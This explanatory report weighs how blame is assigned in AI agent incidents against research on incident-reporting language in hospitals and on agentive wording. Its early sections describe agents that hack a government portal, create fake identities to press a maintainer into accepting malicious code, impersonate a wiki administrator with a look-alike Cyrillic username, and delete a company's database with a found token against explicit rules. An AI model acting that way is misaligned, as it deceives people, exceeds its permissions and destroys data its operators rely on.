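Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has raised the same objection as a law enforcer. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), Ferguson answered that as long as he was chairman he would resist the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". He said that AI companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but that in many cases the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

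The comparison works well when someone tells an agent to break into a website. It is less convincing when the agent breaks in to complete a task it was given, because the person did not tell it to break in.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes how this gap could matter in court. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws cover agents poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally. If an agent has no will of its own, and no employee meant it to enter the portal, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the access. Calling the agent a tool therefore doesn't make its owner liable. A law based on negligence would fit better, because liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable care. The gap is awkward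 for the White House, which wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

Ferguson's statement isn't a legal rule either. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that no statute or court decision supports it, and that Ferguson took a fairly narrow view of liability in his 2024 dissent from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought a company should be liable for a product with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. If the FTC applied a similar test to agents, it would look at what a company knew about their behaviour before the incident, whatever the company called them afterwards.

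### Naming fault too early

Defenders of blame-free language can reply that these critics name a culprit before anyone has finished investigating. WHO's warning that early explanations may be wrong applies to commentators as well as to nurses. Klonick published her article eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. Williams called the incident a massive control failure, but in an email to Forbes he treated that as a strong but unconfirmed suspicion.

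Ferguson's case is more serious because he chairs the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan writes that within a week of the Austin event, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Ferguson had already told an audience what the audit trails showed in many such incidents. He may be right, but the companies could fairly ask whether he would accept evidence that he was wrong.

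The reply is a strong argument against calling a company negligent, but a much weaker one against recording what the company did. OpenAI itself disclosed that it had reduced the safeguards. A first report can name the organisation that made such a decision and leave open whether it was reasonable. If nobody yet knows who made a decision, the report can record that, along with who is investigating and when they expect to publish. Without a date, "under investigation" can easily become the permanent "we don't know yet" that Crawford complains about.

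### When the model's behaviour is a cause

A harder objection to the critics is that the model's behaviour can be a real cause, which an honest account has to describe. In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an agent in its tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. In *'Going rogue'*, Ahmed quotes the institute's statement that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". In the same article, Seth says of a case involving Anthropic that the agents did exactly what people had told them to do. That can't fully explain the fake identities if nobody asked for them.

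The institute's account is also hard to dismiss as criti-hype, since the institute has no model to sell. But it was running the tests, so it had an interest of its own. In the sentences Ahmed quotes, the agents act and the institute finds out what they did. A reader would also need to know what access the institute had given the agents and who was monitoring them.

A writer can avoid the word "rogue" and still describe what the agents did, as Moody (2026) does in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*. He calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes the incidents seriously. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody quotes a description of how they impersonated an administrator by creating an account whose name contained a Cyrillic letter that looks almost identical to the Latin one. Anyone who runs a website can use that detail.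 He also writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months without disclosing it, which a description of the agents alone would leave out.

Brinsa describes a case in which both the agent's behaviour and people's decisions mattered. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem at PocketOS, a small software company. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform didn't require confirmation. If a report said only that the agent went rogue, PocketOS would have no reason to restrict its tokens. Anthropic would likewise have no reason to find out why its model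 had ignored the rules if the report said only that PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

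## Does gentler wording bring in more reports? Evidence from hospitals

Leape said that reporting rises dramatically when a punitive system changes, and hospital records mostly support him. Hospitals and clinics that promised not to punish staff have often received several times as many reports as before. But nearly all of them also made other changes, such as letting staff report anonymously, shortening the form, telling reporters what happened as a result of their reports, or giving prizes. Some also replaced "error" or "near miss" with a gentler term, but nobody appears to have published a trial that changed only the term.

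The next best evidence comes from comparing places that adopted a gentler term with places that didn't, and from hospitals that used the same term but reported at very different rates.

### "Good catches" in Houston

The best-known renaming took place at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which opened a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting close calls in May 2003. Staff sent in few reports. In December 2005 the hospital launched its Good Catch Program on five nursing units and renamed close calls "good catches". Simmons, Mick and colleagues report in *26,000 Close Call Reports* that staff had filed 25,921 reports by July 2007.

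JoAnn Mick, one of the programme's leaders, explained the new name in a trade article, *Enlist staff to find system flaws before errors occur*. She thought "near miss" and "close call" acknowledge an error, while "good catch" acknowledges the nurse's practice. The new name therefore softened the old one and also moved attention from the mistake to the person who stopped it.

The hospital introduced the name along with a baseball-themed contest. Each nursing unit formed a team and scored a point for every report, and the team with the most reports in each division won a pizza party. The vice president of nursing acted as league commissioner, visited the units and gave out pins. Nurses also received training in what to report, an end-of-shift form reminding them to report, weekly scoreboards and news of what the hospital had done about earlier reports.

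Anonymity alone can't explain the increase, because reports had been anonymous since 2003. The effect of the name is harder to separate from the effect of the contest. Simmons and colleagues write that reporting jumped whenever a new season of the contest began or new units joined. The name stayed the same through each jump, so the contest and the extra units probably account for much of the rise. The name may still have helped indirectly, since it would have been hard for a hospital to run a contest for the most errors.

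The size of the increase is also uncertain. *Patient Safety Tool Guide to Increasing Reporting of Potential Medical Errors*, from the trade publication Becker's ASC, gives the figure as 1,468%. Simmons and colleagues don't give that figure or a count for the months before the launch, and they had no comparison group. The number of participating units also grew from five to at least 14, which would have raised the total even if each nurse's reporting rate had stayed the same.

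The programme covered only situations that caused no harm and never reached the patient. A nurse who spots a wrong label has little to fear from reporting it. The morphine overdose did reach the patient, so the night nurse couldn't have called it a good catch. The Houston figures are therefore little evidence of whether gentler wording would have persuaded her to report it.

### Clinics with and without the word "error"

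Two projects by health organisations in North Carolina allow a rough comparison. At a paediatric clinic in Charlotte, Daniel Neuspiel and colleagues set up an anonymous, non-punitive reporting system, with a team from several professions to analyse the reports and recommend changes. The clinic received 216 reports in two and a half years, compared with five in the year before, according to Becker's ASC's *Anonymous, Non-Punitive Error Reporting Can Boost Reporting Frequency*. It had about 26,000 visits a year, according to HealthDay's *Nonpunitive Method Improves Medical Error Reporting*, so the rate rose from about 2 to about 33 reports per 10,000 visits. Both summaries call these reports of "medical errors", so the clinic doesn't seem to have avoided the word "error".

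In *Improved Safety Event Reporting in Outpatient, Nonacademic Practices* (2015), Clegg and colleagues describe a similar project, which drew on Neuspiel's work, at six Novant Health practices. They stressed to clinic leaders that the term was "safety event" and not "error". Reports rose from 19 in the year before to 175 in the year after, or from 1.2 to 11.5 per 10,000 visits. At 27 comparable practices that received no training or feedback, reports fell from 84 to 81. This comparison makes the study the strongest of those on renaming, because anything that affected all of Novant's practices would have shown up in both groups.

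But the six practices changed much more than a word. Previously, staff told a designated colleague about an event, and that person spent about 15 minutes entering it into a computer. Now anyone could fill in an unsigned one-page form and drop it in a box. The researchers also gave each practice a list of events worth reporting, audited the reports every month and gave regular feedback. They had picked practices with proven leaders, who might have raised reporting whatever word was used.

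One practice also raised the average substantially. Its rate rose from 5.9 to 164.6 per 10,000 visits, mainly because staff began to report communication problems. The other five practices ended between 6.0 and 8.2, so this one must have supplied roughly 30% to 50% of the 175 reports.

Clegg and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that the increase came from the practices' safety coaches, who were volunteers trained to encourage safe habits. They compared their three family practices with others that had a coach but none of the other changes. Only one of those other practices reported more than before, with its count rising from one to six, so coaches alone weren't enough to explain the increase. The study has no similar test for the term "safety event".

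Reporting rose about seventeenfold at the Charlotte clinic, which apparently kept the word "error", and about ninefold at the practices that dropped it. The projects differed in too many ways to prove that "error" does no harm, but the rise in Charlotte is some evidence that the word alone doesn't stop staff from reporting.

### When a new term covers more events

A new term can also raise the count because it covers more events. Marshall, Ipsaro and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Physician Reporting of Diagnostic Learning Opportunities*, describe a children's hospital service that had only one report about a diagnosis in four years. They replaced "diagnostic error" with "diagnostic learning opportunity", which they defined as a possible chance to make a better or faster diagnosis. Over 13 weeks, reports rose from 0 to 1.6 per 100 admissions. The doctors also got a new electronic form,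 reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress updates.

Reviewers judged 66% of the cases to be true diagnostic errors. That is about 1.1 per 100 admissions that would have qualified under the old term, still a large increase from none.

The wider definition may matter more to doctors than the friendlier tone, because it lets them report a case before anyone has judged whether they were wrong. It would help even if nobody found the word "error" hurtful.

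Reformers don't agree on which words frighten people. Hospitals have long discussed deaths and complications at "morbidity and mortality" conferences. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference*, a set of recommendations for emergency medicine, proposes renaming the conference because the old name can cause apprehension. The new name includes "error", the word that Clegg and Marshall took out.

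### The same term at four veterans' hospitals

In 1999 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system, began a patient safety programme that encouraged staff to report "close calls". Because every VA hospital used the same term, the term cannot explain differences in reporting between them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, studied four VA facilities between 2002 and 2004. GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004) describes one where staff had rarely reported close calls. The facility's leaders then held more than a hundred small meetings with staff, told them that safety was a priority, and gave a $4 cafeteria certificate for each report, however trivial. Each month, the unit that reported the best close call got a plate of cookies. Staff filed 240 reports in the first six months.

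At another of the four, staff still weren't reporting close calls in the programme's fifth year, and the quality manager didn't know that the VA required it. Across the four facilities, a quarter of the 81 doctors and nurses interviewed were unfamiliar with the idea of a close call, so the term couldn't have encouraged them to report. Only about half of those interviewed knew that they could report confidentially to NASA, which handled such reports for the VA.

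The VA's national figures are larger but harder to interpret. *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards. System innovation* (2002) gives a 900-fold increase in reports of close calls in high-priority categories. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the VA's hospitals, later cited a 30-fold increase in event reports after it adopted a non-punitive approach. It also cited a 1,000-fold increase in investigations of close calls, which is easy to mistake for an increase in reports.

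A 900-fold increase is possible only from a very low base. The VA had traditionally required staff to report adverse events but not close calls, so some of the reporting under the programme was new. The programme also introduced training, software and team investigations. In his Senate testimony, *Patient Safety* (2003), James Bagian, who ran the programme, gave most of the credit to confidentiality and clear definitions. He said the VA could not have achieved the same results without confidentiality. He had a programme to defend and didn't test that claim, but he didn't credit the term "close call" with the increase.

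### Increases without a gentler term

Hospitals have also increased reporting without renaming anything. Researchers in South Australia ran a controlled trial of a redesigned reporting system in 20 units at six hospitals. Ten units kept the existing system. In the other ten, a one-page form replaced a three-page one, and staff could also report by telephone at any hour and received training and feedback. Reports in these units went first to a patient safety manager, because some nurses worried that their own managers used reports against staff.

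Compared with the control units, the redesigned system brought in about 60 more reports per 10,000 inpatient days and about 40 more per 10,000 emergency department visits. It did not improve reporting in intensive care. The researchers could not randomise the units in the big-city hospitals, and reporting also rose in some of the control units, but this is still better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The redesign did not include a new name for incidents.

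Smaller projects point the same way:

- In Turkish paediatric units, Unal and Intepeler (2020), in *Medical error reporting software program development*, replaced written reports with an anonymous web-based system. The rate of medication-error reports rose by 234%.
- An emergency department introduced its own reporting tool, and doctors' reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, according to *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*.
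- Vijayan and Limon (2022), in *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, gave junior doctors teaching, direct feedback and a financial incentive to devise solutions. Their reports rose from between zero and two a month to an average of 10.4.
- In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a hospital gave junior doctors a safety course. Their registered reports rose from 19 to 44 over eight months, though their stated intention to report did not change.

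These increases show that hospitals can get large increases in reports without a gentler term. Wording may still matter, since a gentler term might have increased reports further.

Published successes probably exaggerate what a typical hospital can expect, because projects that changed nothing are less likely to be published. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* included only randomised trials, studies with a comparison group and studies that tracked reporting at many points over time. Only four studies qualified, and two of them showed a significant increase in reporting. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to guide practice.

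### How staff assign blame in reports

Feeser, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *When Safety Event Reporting Is Seen as Punitive*, studied the wording of 513 reports that staff at a university health system had filed in the first half of 2019. Three experts coded a report as punitive if it seemed to blame an individual. They agreed closely, and classed 25% of the reports as punitive, 68% as non-punitive and 7% as unclear.

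The two kinds of report tended to concern different things:

| What the report focused on | Punitive reports | Non-punitive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 41% | 13% |
| An employee's behaviour | 38% | 2% |
| Assessment of the patient | 17% | 4% |
| Equipment | 4% | 19% |
| Behaviour of a patient or relative | 2% | 8% |

Feeser and colleagues conclude that non-punitive wording better identifies the factors that contribute to safety problems. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the event may have determined the wording, rather than the wording affecting what the reporter noticed. Someone reporting a broken monitor has nobody obvious to blame, while someone reporting a rude colleague can hardly avoid mentioning that person. It would be better to have several people report the same event, or to give reporters different instructions and compare what they write.

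The study's title includes the phrase "I've been PSN-ed!" PSN stands for Patient Safety Net, the name of the reporting system. The name is not accusatory, but staff had turned it into a verb for reporting a colleague. If people use reports to complain about one another, a neutral name will soon pick up an unpleasant meaning. The same could happen to "safety event" or "learning opportunity."

Family doctors' practices in England and Wales had a similar problem. In *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (2017), Jennifer Cooper and colleagues examined 2,148 reports from the national database and found that 45% blamed a person. Reporters blamed somebody else in 36% of reports and accepted responsibility themselves in only 2%. People who fear that blame discourages reporting are usually thinking of those who would have to report their own mistakes. Cooper's figures suggest that a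 system can still collect many reports from people who blame others.

Neither Feeser nor Cooper measured how many events went unreported, so their studies show how staff write reports but not whether gentler language would lead them to file more. The studies do give a reason to care about wording even if it doesn't affect the number of reports. A manager who receives a report about a nurse's attitude may never learn that the ward's two telephone systems don't connect.

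### What staff say stops them

*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a Chinese hospital. It found that 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the past year, but only 478 of those nurses (31%) had formally reported one.

Nurses' views of the reporting system best predicted whether they had reported. Li and colleagues asked nurses whether they knew how to report, found it easy, received feedback and believed that reporting prevented harm. A nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on these questions had about 2.2 times the odds of having reported. The link remained when the researchers removed the question about feedback, which could have inflated the link because nurses who report are more likely to receive feedback.

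Fear also had a role. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on a second measure, which combined fear of blame with lack of time, worry about working relationships and other obstacles, had about a third lower odds of reporting. But a separate measure of safety climate, which included whether errors received a "fair, non-punitive response", had no independent link with reporting. It overlapped heavily with a measure of how freely nurses felt they could speak up, so the analysis couldn't separate the two well. The survey also recorded everything at one time, so it can't establish whether the nurses' views or their reporting habits came first. Its results suggest that most near misses will still go unreported if staff can't find the form, even if it is kindly worded.

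Nurses interviewed for *Fix and forget or fix and report* gave a more ordinary reason for not reporting, which was the paperwork. Renaming a near miss a "good catch" would not reduce it. One nurse described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing and putting it back. She had been told that this was a near miss and needed a report, but said that "we would drown in paperwork" if nurses reported every such event.

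Staff in English hospitals face a similar mixture of obstacles. Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reviewed 19 studies and found that time, the nature of the work, a culture of blame and lack of feedback discouraged reporting. They cite a survey of 267 staff in which only 28% of those who had filed a report said they had received feedback, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. Staff who get no feedback and see incidents recur might reasonably stop reporting even if they don't fear blame.

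### Surveys have wording problems too

AHRQ's survey of hospital safety culture, the standard one in the United States, has long included questions about punishment. The original questions included whether staff felt that their mistakes counted against them, whether a report seemed to target the person and not the problem, and whether they worried about mistakes being kept in their personnel files. When AHRQ revised the survey in 2019, it changed the heading from "nonpunitive response to error" to "response to error". It also dropped the question about personnel files and added questions on whether the unit focuses on learning and supports staff involved in errors. A hospital's score could therefore change between versions even if managers treated people the same way.

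Two surveys of nurses in Qatar suggest how much the choice of questions can affect results. In the earlier one, only 23% of answers about non-punitive response were positive. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues, 2023) used a different questionnaire with 212 nurses at a large hospital and found an overall positive score of 75%. Most of that score came from questions about other topics, such as feedback and the quality of the reporting process. On fair treatment after errors, the closest equivalent to the earlier measure, 53% of answers were positive. The surveys had different samples, so some of the remaining difference between 23% and 53% may be real.

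Logroño and colleagues also note that non-punitive response has consistently been the lowest-scoring area in AHRQ's database. This is discouraging because American hospitals have had many years to adopt just culture. Most of the hospitals that replied to Marc Edwards's survey for *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (2018) had adopted it, but he found little sign that staff had come to expect less blame. A hospital can adopt the vocabulary of just culture quickly, but staff will probably judge it by how it treats the next colleague who makes a serious mistake.

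### Why more reports need not mean safer care

The number of reports depends on how many events happen, what share of them staff notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose a ward has 200 near misses a month. Staff notice half and report a tenth of those, which makes 10 reports. The ward then buys better pumps and makes reporting easier. Near misses fall to 150, and staff notice 60% of them and report 40% of those, which makes 36 reports. Reports have more than tripled even though the ward is safer.

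A ward with 720 near misses and the old reporting habits would also file 36 reports. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which ward was more dangerous. Likewise, a company that publishes many AI incidents may be unusually careless or unusually candid.

Nurses in Houston worried that a high number of good catches would make their unit look bad, and a doctor at a VA meeting asked whether reporting many close calls could be bad for a unit. Managers at both places assured staff that high numbers were welcome. GAO warned that the number of reported close calls and adverse events does not show how safe a facility is. Bagian told the Senate that counting "in itself is of very little value".

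Koike, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports*, analysed 96,332 reports filed over 16 years at a large Japanese hospital. Besides declaring a blame-free policy, the hospital trained staff every year, gave them feedback and kept improving its software. Reports of near misses and harmless incidents rose first. Reports of incidents that needed treatment rose significantly only in the last period, and reports of death or the most serious harm did not rise significantly.

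If the hospital had become more dangerous, the most serious reports would probably have increased too. Koike and colleagues think that staff first got used to reporting events with little at stake and later overcame their fear of reporting harm. Their explanation is plausible, but the most serious events were too rare to conclude much from, and the study had no comparison group. If they are right, a year or two of rising near-miss reports would be weak evidence that staff feel safe reporting their worst mistakes.

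Rewards make totals even harder to interpret. A nurse who earns a point or a cafeteria certificate for each report has a reason to report trivial events. Houston received 25,921 reports in under 20 months, or more than 1,300 a month. At ten minutes each, reading them would take over 200 hours a month, not counting the time needed to fix any problems. In England, critics quoted by Louch and colleagues complained that health services "collect too much and do too little". Some English clinicians thought their colleagues filled in reports to meet targets.

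One response is to ask for fewer but better reports. A large American hospital piloted a programme called the SAFE Loop, in which each nursing unit picks one kind of event to focus on for a set period. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, nurses learn to write more informative reports about these events, then hear what investigators found and what the hospital plans to do. The pilot showed that the programme was feasible but did not show that it made patients safer.

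What happens after a report is a better sign of success than the number of reports. Nurses in Houston kept replacing intravenous tubing that leaked. After they reported it, the hospital contacted the manufacturer, which traced the leak to a faulty weld and changed its process. At a VA hospital, a nurse reached for liquid Tylenol and found concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill, in the same drawer and in similar packaging. On a warning poster, the hospital recommended removing the liquid form of potassium chloride from stock. A single report could have led to either fix.

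Measuring harm directly is better still. Bagian told the Senate that 31 VA medical centres had reduced major injuries from falls by more than 60%, which he attributed to a joint project on falls. This figure counts injured patients, so it is less likely than a count of near-miss reports to reflect a change in reporting habits.

### How much credit wording deserves

None of the hospital studies measures the effect of wording. Reports increased greatly both with and without a gentler term, and reporting varied widely among VA hospitals that used the same one. This suggests that wording usually matters less than an easy form, visible support from managers and a reply to the person who reported. A hospital that can make only one change should probably simplify the form. But changing a word costs almost nothing, so even a small benefit might be worthwhile.

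There are two good reasons to expect some benefit from gentler wording. First, people reporting an "event" don't have to decide whether anyone made a mistake. Second, they may feel less shame. Before the VA designed its system, health workers said in focus groups and surveys that they considered embarrassment and damage to their reputation to be punishment. A nurse can therefore feel humiliated by a form headed "error report" even if the hospital has promised not to discipline her.

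Researchers could run a fairly simple, fair test by randomly assigning clinics to ask about either "errors" or "safety events", with the same form, definition, anonymity and feedback. At the reporting rate Clegg found before his project, detecting a doubling of reports would take roughly 200,000 visits in each group, or more if reporting varied a lot between clinics. His 27 comparison practices alone handled more than 550,000 visits a year. Detecting a 10% increase would take more than ten million visits in each group, and the existing studies can't rule out an effect of that size.

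## Does softer wording reduce accountability?

Softer wording could reduce accountability in two ways. Readers might blame someone less for the same event, or a report with a gentler label might go to people who have no power to act on it. Psychologists have tested the first effect in experiments. The evidence on labels comes mostly from scandals: a faulty ignition switch at General Motors, baby deaths at an English hospital trust, and deaths that medical device makers reported as something else.

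Readers tend to blame a person more when a sentence makes that person the actor, but the effect is usually modest and doesn't reliably extend to AI companies. In the scandals, how an event was categorized mattered more than the tone, because the category helped determine whether any outsider looked at the event.

### Naming the person who did it

In the best-known experiment, reported in *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), 236 Stanford students read one of two accounts of a fire started by a restaurant customer called Mrs. Smith. In the agentive version, she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", while in the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". In both, she reaches for the burning napkin and jumps back from the table, so readers of either version could work out that she had caused the fire.

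Students who read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other students rated it at 4.01. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 on average, compared with $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame. Agentive wording still added $153 to the average payment, but the panel's rating mattered more. Students asked for $426 when the panel had rated her blame low and $974 when it had rated her blame high. If an outside body reviews a case, its finding may therefore outweigh the phrasing of the first report.

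The third experiment used an event most people already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some of the 589 participants read that he "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore". The first group gave Timberlake 39% of the blame, compared with 30% in the second, and would have fined him about $89,000, compared with $58,000. The wording made a similar difference whether or not people had watched a video of the incident.

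Participants could also fine the broadcaster, CBS, and the wording did not change how they treated it. But neither account mentioned CBS, so the experiment can't show what happens when a writer names an organisation.

It also didn't test the passive voice. "The candle toppled" suggests that the candle fell by itself, while "the pump was set to 50" still implies that somebody set it. Agentless sentences in hospital reports are often passive, so they may hide the actor less well.

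Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments and got the original results with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'He Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found that wording affected the judgements of American undergraduates.

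In a master's thesis from Zagreb, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, Posavec (2023) tested whether the effect extends beyond restaurant fires. She asked 462 young adults to judge 13 different accidents described in Croatian. Agentive wording significantly changed blame in four of the accidents and punishment in none. Four significant results in 13 tests is more than chance would normally produce, so the effect on blame is probably real, but it clearly depends on the story and perhaps on the language.

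### Wording can follow blame

Records of real cases show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Trials whose records contained "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, compared with 70% for "it broke". For "burned it" and "it burned", the figures were 77% and 57%. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that the verbs may have influenced the jury, or that people may have used stronger verbs when the defendant was more obviously guilty.

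*Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, has the same difficulty. It covers more than 22,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Writers whom readers blamed differed from other writers in how often they referred to themselves in the passive voice and how often they described themselves as the person acting. The grammar may have affected the readers, or people who had behaved badly may have written differently.

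*Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* gives direct evidence that judgement affects wording. Participants watched an event, described it and judged who should pay for the damage. Those who thought the act was intentional were more likely to choose agentive verbs. So a nurse who writes "the pump was set to 50" may be hiding a colleague's mistake, or may believe the colleague wasn't to blame. Someone who counts agentless sentences in a company's reports can't tell the two apart without looking at the underlying events.

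### Road crashes and missing facts

News reports of road crashes resemble company statements about AI agents more than the restaurant fire does, because they often describe a machine as the actor. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, asks why people say "a car hit a person" when they would never say "a hammer hit a person". Her article describes an experiment led by Tara Goddard, who teaches urban planning at Texas A&M University. According to Gizmodo, 999 people each read one of three accounts of a driver killing a pedestrian.

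The first account followed the usual style of news reports. The second made the driver the actor and replaced "accident" with "crash". In an example from *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (Nira, 2020), "A car jumped the curb" became "A driver drove over the curb". Readers of the second account blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less. The third made similar changes and added facts about the road and other pedestrian deaths.

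von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people and published detailed results:

| | Usual news style | Driver as actor | Driver as actor, with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Share of other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
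| Readers who wanted the driver's licence revoked | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |

Making the driver the actor raised the driver's share by 4.6 percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is less than half the effect in the restaurant experiment, even though the German researchers changed more of the wording. They rewrote the headline, used "collision" instead of "accident", named the driver instead of the car, and removed passive and reflexive verbs.

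The added facts had a larger effect. Readers learned that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year. In this version the pedestrian was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, while in the other two he was in the road "for as yet unknown reasons". The researchers also removed the statement that the driver had overlooked him. They made these changes together, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

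The row for other factors is the most useful for incident reports. The figure stayed at 7.5% when only the verbs changed. Only the added facts led readers to look beyond the two people involved, and those readers were also more likely to mention infrastructure and less likely to mention bad weather. The American results were similar. Support for changes to the road was about 85% among readers of either shorter account and 93% among those who read the extra facts.

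Information about the wider system can make readers harsher toward an individual, though people sometimes worry that it will excuse that person. In Germany, support for jailing the driver rose from 14% to 21% when readers got the added facts, probably in part because those facts included speeding. Readers might have become more lenient if the facts had been about poor street lighting.

### When the actor is an AI system

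Experiments have tested whether holding an AI system responsible reduces the responsibility assigned to the people behind it. The results so far conflict.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* on a portrait made with machine learning, which Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. They described this kind of system to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an artist in its own right. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, but also more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm.

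The published statistics imply about 320 participants and shifts of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, if the groups were of equal size. The artist resembles a deployer or user, and the technologist resembles a developer. Calling the AI an agent therefore moved responsibility towards the developer, which is not what critics of the phrase "rogue AI" would expect. The comparison is limited because the two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in how human it sounded, and because an AI company testing its own model is both developer and user.

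In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor asked students directly about a company. The students read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The 122 students included in the analysis rated the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

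Petersen and Almor conclude that the agentive version made people hold the company less responsible, but the evidence for this is weak. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agentive version (72) than in the other (69). Petersen and Almor consider the averages uninformative because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They relied instead on a statistical model that also accounted for each student's experience with AI.

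In that model, the effect on the company's responsibility is only just significant. The reported p-value is 0.036, though the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.044, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. The researchers had also compared several models before choosing this one. The study justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that agentive wording protects AI companies.

A larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found little or no effect. It analysed answers from 815 American adults, most of whom read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems in either human-like or plainer language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people ranked the user,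 the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for both kinds of technology, the results favoured the hypothesis that the language made no difference to any of the three responsibility rankings, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect.

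However, the ranking may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect. To check that a single reading could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles warning of catastrophe from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The lack of change from milder wording is therefore weaker evidence that wording has no effect. The articles were also general explainers, and nobody read two versions of the same incident.

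An experiment with mock jurors helps explain why the results vary. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving AI between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36% put some fault on the AI at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

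Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the deployer answers for its AI, the deployer's share should rise to 55%. One juror who started with these figures made that change. Another divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which left the deployer with 47%. A third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%.

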